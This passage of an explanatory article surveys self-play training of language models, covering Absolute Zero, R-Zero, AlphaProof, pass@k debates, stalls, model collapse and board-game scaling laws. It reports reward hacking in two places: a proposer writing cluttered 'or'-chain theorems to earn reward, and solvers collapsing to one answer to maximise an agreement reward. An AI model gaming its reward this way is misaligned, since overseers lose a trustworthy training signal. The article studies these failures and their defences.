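| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | General reasoning | 26.3 | 31.2 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 48.6 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker-8B | Mathematics | 36.4 | 38.5 |

Absolute Zero's 15-point gain in mathematics is the most surprising, because the model had practised only on puzzles about Python programs. Some of the individual tests are small, though. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems, and the number solved rose from two to six (6.7% to 20%).

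Zhao and colleagues also claim that their model beat similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had collected. It averaged 50.4% across programming and mathematics, compared with 48.6% for the best of the others. The average weights the two subjects equally, but most of the other models had trained on only one. In programming alone, the lead was 0.3 points, too little to mean much. In mathematics alone, several models trained on human-collected mathematics problems outperformed it, the best reaching 45.8%. With Llama as the base model, human-collected problems also gave the larger overall gain. Self-generated problems seem to have been nearly as useful for training as human-collected ones, which is impressive given that nobody had to write them.

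Much of the improvement in R-Zero did not depend on the proposer learning to set better problems. When Huang and colleagues used questions from an untrained proposer, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 48.6% to 52.1% in mathematics, about two-thirds of its full gain. The 4-billion-parameter model achieved one-third of its full gain.

The size of the gains on individual tests is also uncertain. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the original paper, ran R-Zero again on the 4-billion-parameter model. On problems from the AMC, an American school competition, the original paper had reported an improvement from 45.7% to 57.3%, but in the new run the score rose only from 47.5% to 48.2%. On grade-school word problems the new run had the larger gain, 18 points against 4. Its average over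 nine tests rose by about six points, so the overall effect is probably real. The same base model reached a higher average, 54.3% against R-Zero's 48.2%, when other researchers trained it on 232,000 questions collected from the web.

Self-generated problems may be more useful as preparation for training on human-labelled ones. Huang and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher when it trained with R-Zero before training on human-labelled problems than when it trained on those problems alone.

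### What "zero data" leaves out

The "zero" in both names refers to the problems and answers used in reinforcement learning. The base models had already learned from vast amounts of human writing, including code and mathematics. Before any self-play, Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter Coder model solved 80.5% of the problems in one standard programming test. People also chose the kinds of problem, wrote the instructions for both roles, and provided the Python interpreter. The proposer's only example was a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues think even this was unnecessary. They are probably right, since the model could already write programs, whereas a network with random weights would hardly ever produce a valid one.

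How much a model gains depends heavily on the data it was trained on beforehand. The Coder version of Qwen, which had been trained on more code, started 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. The same method raised the combined score of the similarly sized Llama model about a third as much as it raised the Coder model's.

A model's pretraining data also affects the problems it proposes. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several language models write 1,000 questions each without any examples. Different models produced markedly different collections, which the researchers attribute to the models' pretraining. They scored each collection's variety by estimating how many distinct kinds of question it contained. The most varied collection, from DeepSeek-V4, scored 12, while 175 human-written tasks scored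 20. When a model could draw on all the human-written tasks, its questions scored 29.

An experiment with board games provides stronger evidence that training can draw out a model's existing knowledge. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a separate program to play the games through self-play and tree search. They turned records of its searches into written explanations of why one move was better than another, then trained language models on these explanations. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 36.6%.

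The records contained no algebra or geometry, so the model must have known the mathematics already. The training may have given it a useful habit, such as comparing alternatives before choosing, or simply taught it to finish with an answer in the expected form. Base models are trained to continue text, and when they are asked a question without examples, many of their responses are badly formatted or make no sense. A double-digit gain in mathematics scores therefore doesn't show that a model has learned any mathematics.

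### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is much closer to AlphaZero than either of these systems, and its achievements are harder to explain away. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes how it proves theorems in Lean by treating each proof as a single-player game. A position is the list of statements still to be proved, along with the facts available for proving them. A move is a "tactic", a line of Lean code that might start an induction or simplify an equation. Lean carries out the tactic and returns the new position, and AlphaProof wins when nothing is left to prove. It loses a point for each move, as in TensorGame.

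A network with about three billion weights supplies the policy and the value, here an estimate of how far the proof is from the end. An important difference from AlphaZero's tree search is that some tactics split a statement into several parts, such as separate cases for even and odd numbers. The system must prove every part, so an easy part doesn't make up for an impossible one.

The network had first learned from code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs. It then needed far more problems to practise on than people had written in Lean. DeepMind's researchers used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Many of the translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is usually still a statement that is either true or false. AlphaProof tried both to prove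 and to disprove each statement, and Lean accepted only valid proofs, so the system could learn from a proof even when the statement did not match the original problem.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued training after receiving the problem. A language model wrote many variants of the problem, including special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then ran its usual training on the variants and the original together. Some variants were easy enough to prove at once, and what the network learned from them helped it with harder ones. Smaller matrix sizes had served a similar purpose for AlphaTensor, but people had chosen those in advance, while AlphaProof got new variants for each problem.

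DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after experts translated them into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. One of these was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five of the more than 600 contestants solved completely. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Contestants have nine hours for all six problems, whereas AlphaProof needed days of computation for a single problem.

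Lean checked every step of these proofs, so none of them could be a lucky guess. They also show that practice on self-generated variants can help a system solve problems that it doesn't solve with its general training and search. But AlphaProof had a tree search, an exact checker and a million human problems to start from. Most reinforcement learning on language models has no tree search and rewards only the final answer, and the evidence that it produces new abilities is weaker.

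### More reliable or more able

The best-known challenge came from the same Tsinghua laboratory as Absolute Zero, weeks earlier, and the two papers share several authors. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts.

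These experiments used training problems that came from people, so they did not involve proposer–solver self-play. But the solver in Absolute Zero or R-Zero learns in much the same way, so any limit on this kind of learning would also apply to self-play, unless better-chosen problems can overcome it.

Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, on six mathematics benchmarks. They gave the base and trained models the same instructions, without worked examples, and let each answer run to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments). They also tested models on programming problems and problems with pictures.

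The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. Two models known for strong AIME results started almost 30% ahead of their base models but still fell behind when the number of attempts was large. During training, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

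A small example shows how a model can get better and narrower at once. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and the other three never. Its pass@1 has gone from 5% to 63%. But the chance that the base model solves a given problem at least once in 128 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{128} \approx 99.9\%$$

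so its pass@128 is nearly 100%, while the trained model's is stuck at 70%.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave reasonably high probability to the solutions their trained versions wrote, which suggests that those lines of reasoning were already in the base models. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, did expand the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but does not expand the range of problems they can solve.

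The way these algorithms learn helps to explain the result. A common method samples a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, give the probability of a group with no signal: if each of $G$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, it is

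$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem 25% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 10% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, they will all fail 92% of the time. For the model to keep learning from harder problems, the number of attempts has to grow roughly in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the success rate, and this soon takes too much compute. Most of the training signal therefore comes from problems that the model already solves fairly often.

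Explorer-Zero, which Liu and colleagues developed at Qualcomm, gets a signal from some of these failures by giving partial credit. It trains agents to carry out long tasks in simulated environments, such as a set of everyday phone apps. The proposer explores the environment, completes a task of its own choosing and saves the environment's state at several points during the task. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only a description of the task. If it fails, it still earns credit for each saved state it reached, so eight failed attempts can earn different rewards.

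The 30-billion-parameter agent completed 59.7% of the test tasks in the phone-app environment. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks reached 62.7%, and the best earlier self-play method reached about 52%. The human-written tasks and their checks took five months of work to build. The result shows that a proposer can replace most of that work when software can compare two states of the environment. It does not show whether the base model could have completed the same tasks given hundreds of attempts.

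### When a correct answer is a guess

Pass@k has a weakness in mathematics, where the checker usually looks only at the final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average. That is negligible at $k = 1$, but at $k = 1{,}024$ the program would be expected to "solve" about 64% of the problems.

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1024} \approx 64\%$$

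of the problems without doing any mathematics. Language models guess better than that. If a model can narrow the answer down to 50 equally plausible numbers, it has a 92% chance of hitting the right one within 128 attempts.

Guessing probably helps base models more than trained ones, because base models' answers vary more. A trained model that makes the same mistake every time never reaches the right answer by luck. Part of the base models' advantage at large $k$ could therefore come from lucky guesses.

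Because a model can reach a correct answer by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the correct answers. They chose problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck matters most. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Most of the successes therefore came from sound reasoning, but the AIME comparison covers only a handful of problems. Programming gives clearer evidence, since a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

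Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a larger scale. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both the right answer and reasoning that another language model judged sound. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME even with many attempts per problem (large $k$). This weakens the case that training narrows what a model can do in mathematics, although the judge can make mistakes and may be more lenient towards a trained model's tidy style.

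A high pass@k is also useful only if someone can identify the correct attempt. A base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can still deliver the solution if there is an exact checker, though slowly and expensively. Without a checker, the user can't tell which of the thousand answers is right, so for most practical purposes the model can't solve the problem. In that case, training that raises its success rate to 90% gives the user something new.

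The idea that a base model already "contains" a solution also loses its meaning if $k$ can grow without limit. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any proof. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo Zero would have learned nothing, because a player that moves at random would eventually play a perfect game. Yue and colleagues make a similar point about random text, and reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which are practical numbers to run. Their finding is best read as a claim about what base models can do within that many attempts.

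### Longer training and harder tasks

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia gave the most direct reply in *ProRL*, arguing that earlier experiments had stopped too early and concentrated on mathematics, where base models were already strong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following tasks. To keep training stable for that long, they penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, and from time to time replaced that copy with a newer one.

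On some mathematics benchmarks, training improved the model's first attempt but narrowed the range of problems it solved at large $k$, as Yue and colleagues had found. On other tasks, including some programming problems and logic puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead no matter how many attempts the starting model had. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest, and the starting model never solved some puzzles that the trained model solved often.

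The starting model in this experiment had already learned from written solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so it was not a typical base model. It could have picked up methods from those solutions that reinforcement learning then made usable. It is also unclear what examples of each type of puzzle the starting model had already seen, which makes it hard to tell a new ability from one it already had but rarely showed.

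Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch on synthetic reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult for the model but not out of reach. The models could also carry a skill over to a new kind of setting, provided that the pretraining data had included at least a little of that setting.

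These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. If a base model already solves nearly every problem of a certain type within a few hundred attempts, pass@k has almost no room to rise, and training can only make the model more reliable or narrower. If the base model usually fails but sometimes succeeds, it has room to improve, and its successes provide a training signal. The proposers in Absolute Zero and R-Zero are designed to generate problems in that range, which is sound in principle. But the main evidence for both systems is average scores from one attempt per problem, or close to it, and these scores can't distinguish new abilities from better use of old ones.

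Experiments in 2026 have started to measure this more directly. Bailey and colleagues report that their self-play system for Lean proved theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems never did. The question is still open for the most capable models, and outsiders can do little to answer it because the leading American companies don't release the base models needed for a comparison.

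## Why self-play training stalls and what keeps it going

AlphaGo Zero's larger network trained on its own games for 40 days, but language models that train on their own problems usually stop improving after a few rounds, and many then get worse. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it along the way on 500 mathematics problems it had not trained on.

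| Round | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell under all six self-training methods tested, including Absolute Zero. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, by Yu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with another method also levelled off, improving from 45.3% to 50.6% in three rounds and gaining little or nothing in further rounds.

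Training can stall for several reasons, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

### Players that go round in circles

The oldest of these problems comes from two-player games. A player that trains only against its latest version learns to beat that version, but may not get better in general. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player that always chooses rock can learn to always choose paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new version beats the previous one every time, yet after three rounds the player is back where it started. Google DeepMind (2019) called this "chasing its tail" and linked it to forgetting, since the newest version may no longer be able to beat an older one.

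AlphaGo Zero's designers saw no such cycles in Go, but they are common in StarCraft II, a computer game in which players build economies and armies in real time and see only part of what their opponent is doing. Every plan has a counter-plan, which has a counter-plan of its own. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, from 2019, dealt with this through a "league" of players. From time to time the league adds a frozen copy of an agent, which stays available as an opponent. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three kinds of agent:

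- Main agents train against themselves and all the frozen players.
- Main exploiters train only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters train against all the frozen players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

The main agents also play more games against the opponents they lose to most often. To see why exploiters help, suppose a main agent in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An exploiter that always chooses paper wins half its games and loses a quarter. Training against it pushes the main agent away from rock. An exploiter can gain an advantage unless the main agent chooses all three equally often.

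AlphaStar combined self-play with human data to reach a rating above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Its agents started from a network trained on human games, and the league could reset exploiters to that network. According to the paper, finding new strategies in StarCraft by simple self-play is intractable. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later improved the league by giving each exploiter a particular goal, which made the exploiters much better at finding weaknesses.

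Theorem proving doesn't have this problem in the same form, because a proof that Lean accepts stays correct whatever the proposer does next. When training stalls in theorem proving, the problem tends to start with the proposer.

### Hard problems that teach nothing

In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the proposer earns its reward by setting problems of the right difficulty, but a difficult problem is not always useful. Bailey and colleagues at Stanford University found that in long training runs the proposer learns to exploit this by writing theorems whose conclusions are long chains of alternatives joined by "or". To prove "A or B or C", the solver has to prove only one of the three, so a long chain can be confusing to read but easy to prove once the solver picks the right part. The proposer probably writes these theorems because some attempts to prove them succeed and others fail, which earns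 it a good reward even though the solver learns little mathematics.

Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), has two defences. The proposer bases each problem on a particular unsolved target, and the guide, a third copy of the model, scores the result. The base model is DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a Lean prover with 7 billion parameters. The targets come from a collection of statements that software had translated into Lean. The researchers removed statements that earlier provers solved easily or disproved, drew 5,000 of the rest at random, and dropped those that an OpenAI model judged impossible to prove, which left 3,323 targets.

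A round of training has four steps:

1. For each target that the solver has never solved, the proposer writes one related but simpler problem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver learns from its correct proofs, but only on problems where at most half of its attempts succeeded.
4. The proposer learns from the reward

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

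If a share $s$ of the attempts at a new problem succeeded, $R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1-s$. It is zero if every attempt failed, or if the problem was among the easiest 30% of its batch. The guide's score is

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\left(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\right)$$

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

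Suppose the solver proves a new lemma in two of eight attempts, so that $R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0.75. If the guide gives the lemma 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity and finds no redundancy, $R_{\text{guide}}$ is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 before the program rescales rewards within each batch. An equally difficult lemma whose conclusion is cluttered with unrelated alternatives gets a reward of zero. A simple, uncluttered lemma that has nothing to do with the target can still get 3 from the guide, so the formula penalizes clutter more than irrelevance.

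The guide does not learn during self-play training, but it had to be trained beforehand. DeepSeek-Prover, which serves as the guide, had become so specialised in Lean that it gave its scores in the required format only 54.7% of the time. The researchers fixed this by training it on 2,048 examples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

### How far Self-Guided Self-Play got

Bailey and colleagues ran SGS for about 200 rounds, much longer than earlier experiments of this kind, and generated over six billion tokens. They compared it with three versions of ordinary reinforcement learning on the target problems alone. The best of the three trained the solver exactly as SGS does, but without a proposer.

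The researchers measured success by the share of the 3,323 targets that the solver had proved at least once. They fitted a curve to this share over time and extrapolated it to estimate each method's ceiling. The estimated ceiling for SGS was 7% higher than the one for ordinary reinforcement learning, which SGS passed within 80 rounds.

SGS solved almost 10%, or about 130, of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in four million attempts. SGS had eight million attempts, though it was making progress on these problems from the start. The comparison also favours SGS because it uses only problems that one particular run of ordinary reinforcement learning missed. A second run, with different random choices, would probably have solved a few of them. Even so, steady progress on problems where ordinary training received no reward is good evidence that the proposer's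 problems served as stepping stones.

The records of the run also provide some evidence that the easier problems helped. For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, Bailey and colleagues found that as the solver got closer to proving a target, more of the problems written for that target were suitable for training. However, a solver that was improving for other reasons might produce the same pattern.

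The 7-billion-parameter model reportedly also overtook a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover, but only after making more than a thousand attempts at each problem and training on its successes, while the larger model had four attempts at each and no practice on them. The score also doesn't measure performance on problems outside the set. It is a fair measure of the stated goal, which was to prove as many of these 3,323 theorems as possible.

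### What each part contributed

To find out which parts of SGS mattered, Bailey and colleagues changed them and repeated the training.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposer sees no target problem, and there is no guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No guide | Estimated ceiling of 65.5%, compared with 67.1% for the complete system |
| Proposer does not learn | Better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than learning without a guide |
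| Solver learns by CISPO, a standard method that compares attempts within a group | Same ceiling as CISPO without any self-play |

The targets made the most difference. Without them, the proposer wrote many problems that were hard for the solver but did not help it solve the targets.

From about four million attempts onwards, the solver without the guide had far more usable training problems than the complete system, yet it proved fewer targets. More than 80% of the new problems came to have an "or" in the conclusion, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. The guide kept both figures close to normal.

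The guide's effect on the final score is much less certain. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data from the main run, the estimated ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%. If both ceilings have independent errors of that size, the error in their difference is about $\sqrt{2} \times 1.1 \approx 1.6$ points, as large as the difference itself. Refitting data from one run also doesn't measure how much a second run would differ. The complete system was ahead throughout training, which is some evidence that the guide raises the ceiling, but the evidence that it improves the problems is much stronger.

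*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) suggests why extra problems can be worthless. It treats theorems as points in a graph and measures the diversity of a prover's knowledge by how many theorems lie within a set number of steps of those it already knows. By this measure, a thousand variations on one convoluted statement may add hardly anything, because they are all close to the same theorems.

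A proposer that doesn't learn can't get worse through training, but the solver soon learns to solve everything the proposer is likely to write. The number of useful new problems then falls, and training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again. AlphaProof also relied on a fixed language model to write problem variants, but it used them to work on one problem at a time, so it may have had less need for a proposer that keeps up with the solver over hundreds of rounds.

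The CISPO experiment shows how the solver can cause a stall. When the solver was trained with CISPO, its answers quickly lost their variety. If its eight attempts at a problem are nearly identical, they usually all succeed or all fail. In both cases the proposer gets no reward, and so no signal about which problems are better. With the usual training method, which ignores problems the solver already solves more than half the time, the solver's answers stayed varied and the proposer kept learning. Bailey and colleagues think CISPO could also work with an addition that preserves variety, such as a bonus for less predictable answers.

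The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found with pass@k is more harmful in self-play, because it also removes the signal the proposer needs to set better problems.

### Keeping bad problems out

Other researchers blame the stalls on the data rather than the rewards. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the output of Python programs that it wrote itself, and varied three things. The filter admitted either every program or only those that ran and gave the same output twice. The solver, which predicted the outputs, earned its reward either for being correct or for agreeing with its other attempts. The proposer, which wrote the programs, estimated their difficulty using either the real output or the output it had claimed in advance. The researchers repeated the experiment with a programming language of 15 operators, in which every program has exactly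 one possible output.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer relies on | Python accuracy | Tiny-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Correct output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Correct output | Claimed output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.2% | 38% |
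| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |

Even a solver that never saw a correct answer improved greatly on Python when the filter was on. Without the filter, every version failed, including those that rewarded correct answers. The proposer had started to write programs whose output depends on things like the random order in which Python stores some data, so no answer was reliably right. Such programs can't be written in the tiny language, and solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting level there.

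Solvers rewarded for agreement failed in both languages for a different reason. A solver can most easily make its 16 attempts agree by giving the same answer to every question. Once it does, the reward is at its maximum and the solver has nothing left to learn from it. In Python, this happened sooner when the proposer relied on real outputs, apparently because its cleaner problems were easier to agree on.

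Even a partial failure of the filter can cause trouble. When it let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new problems of the same kind did not collapse until the filter let through 40% of those programs, so a developer who watches only test scores could miss the problem for some time.

Training with a strict filter stayed stable under every reward Pu and colleagues tried. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) therefore overstates the role of the reward when it concludes from this study that training collapses by default if either the filter or the reward's link to reality fails.

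A model can stop improving even when its training is stable. Pu and colleagues report that stable runs reached a ceiling because the proposer could produce only so many new problems. A filter like theirs can check that a problem has a definite answer, but not whether anyone would learn from solving it. Lean is also a strict filter, since it rejects malformed statements and wrong proofs, yet the proposer in SGS still drifted into useless problems when it had no guide.

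### Models that train on their own output

A related worry is "model collapse", which happens when each generation of a model trains on text or images that the previous generation produced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) made the problem widely known. Rare features tend to disappear first. Suppose 1% of the original examples have some unusual feature, and a model that has correctly learned this rate generates 100 new examples. The chance that none of them has the feature is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on those 100 examples can't recover the feature.

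Small errors also accumulate. Take a model that only has to estimate an average from $n$ measurements, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Its estimate has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If it generates $n$ artificial measurements around that estimate and the next model uses only those, a new error adds to the old one, and after $g$ generations the variance is $g\sigma^2/n$. Now suppose that each generation keeps all earlier data, including the real measurements. At generation $g$, the newest batch is only $1/g$ of the total, so its error counts for only $1/g$ as much, and the variance is

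$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{g^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After 100 generations, the variance is 100 times its original value if each generation discards the old data, but less than 1.64 times if each generation keeps it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to a wide range of statistical models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that accumulating data prevents collapse rather than just delaying it.

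Researchers disagree about whether mixing real and synthetic data prevents collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving, and *Position* (2025), which reviews the dispute, quotes researchers who say that collapse generally persists in mixed data. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. In the example above, keeping the old data stops the error from growing without limit, but the artificial measurements never make the estimate better than the real ones alone did. This should reassure developers who fear that a model will keep getting worse, but it gives them no reason to expect that adding more of the model's own output will improve it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping the old data works under standard assumptions, even when real data becomes a tiny fraction of the total, but also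 constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and the model collapses quickly.

Self-play differs from these experiments because it filters what the model writes before training on it. When an exact checker removes the wrong answers, errors can't build up in the same way. R-Zero is closer to the unfiltered case because it accepts whatever answer most attempts agree on. A checker also can't bring back correct solutions the model has stopped producing. In Wang and colleagues' run of R-Zero, the number of different correct solutions per problem fell by almost half after the peak, much as rare examples disappear in model collapse.

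### Running out of things to learn

A loop could avoid all these failures and still stall because its data has nothing more to teach. The data-processing inequality doesn't say when this will happen, since it ignores how much work it takes to find something out. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, use a measure that depends on the learner. Among all models within a certain size and computing budget, let $P^\star$ be the one that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

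$$\text{total length} = |P^\star| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P^\star(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the model, which represents the patterns it learned from the data. The second is what the model still cannot predict. Both terms are small for a million copies of the same sum. A million coin tosses give a small first term and a large second one, because there is no pattern to learn. Useful training data has a large first term, but the size of that term depends on the learner. A set of advanced proofs may contain rich patterns for a strong model and look as random as coin tosses to a weak one.

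Liu and colleagues argue that self-play can continue only if the amount of learnable information keeps growing, which requires three things. The proposer and the checker must improve along with the solver, the model must get more parameters or more time to think, and the system must seek information from outside itself. In a small experiment with puzzles like those in Absolute Zero, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply during training instead of rising. This fits their diagnosis but doesn't show that all three requirements are necessary. They acknowledge that their measure is new and not yet widely validated, and that a pattern can be learnable without being useful.

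Wang and colleagues used a similar idea to build a warning signal. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's problems and answers, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's data. A difference close to zero means the new data closely resembles the old. In the R-Zero run, the difference reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, the warning came one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping when the signal stayed low raised the average final score from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a point below the score from the best possible stopping points.

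The signal measures novelty, not usefulness, so it might miss a proposer that is just producing a new kind of convoluted problem. Stopping early preserves what the model has learned but doesn't teach it more. Wang and colleagues then added outside problems similar to the ones the model was getting wrong, which raised its mathematics average further, from 53.6% to 55.7%.

Small amounts of human data seem to help in much the same way. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu and colleagues modified R-Zero to give the proposer up to five human-written examples before it writes a question, and to train the solver on a mix of human and generated questions. The human questions are a small sample of the 232,000 web questions that other researchers had used to train the same base models.

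| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| With 1% of the human questions | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| With 5% of the human questions | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| Another method, with the full collection | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The larger model did as well with about 11,600 human questions as with the full collection, while the smaller model did better with the full collection. Another system, SPICE, gives the proposer documents to write questions about and takes the answers from the text. It reached 51.4% and 55.4% on the same tests, so the outside material doesn't have to be ready-made problems.

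*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) kept improving for at least ten rounds without any outside problems, while R-Zero and a similar method got worse after two. It replaces the checker with a judge, a model that scores answers. Like a fixed proposer, a fixed judge eventually stops helping the solver improve, because it can no longer tell the solver's better answers from its worse ones. J-Zero therefore trains the judge too, on pairs of answers where one is probably better because of how the system produced it. For instance, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task should usually beat one written in a single attempt. The judge began as an existing 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to rate answers, so even this loop relied on outside judgement to start.

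## How much capability more computation buys

A training loop that never stalls can still need too much computation ("compute" for short) to be useful. One AlphaTensor run took about 30 years of chip time, and a method that needs ten times as much compute for each small improvement will soon exceed anyone's budget. To estimate how much compute an improvement will take, researchers train systems with different amounts of it and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results, and the simplest of these curves come from board games.

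### Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty as well as the compute. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved copies during training, and had the copies play about 700 million games to establish their Elo ratings. He set the top of the scale using a separate program that plays perfectly on these boards.

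On each board, the best rating for a given amount of compute stayed near random play at first, then rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Along that line, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points. At that rate, a player with twice its opponent's compute is about 150 points ahead and should win 70% of the games. Jones gives the figure as roughly two-thirds and compares it with a simpler game, in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. In that game, a player with twice the compute also wins two-thirds of the time. Training might therefore work a little like drawing from a pool of strategies, though Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

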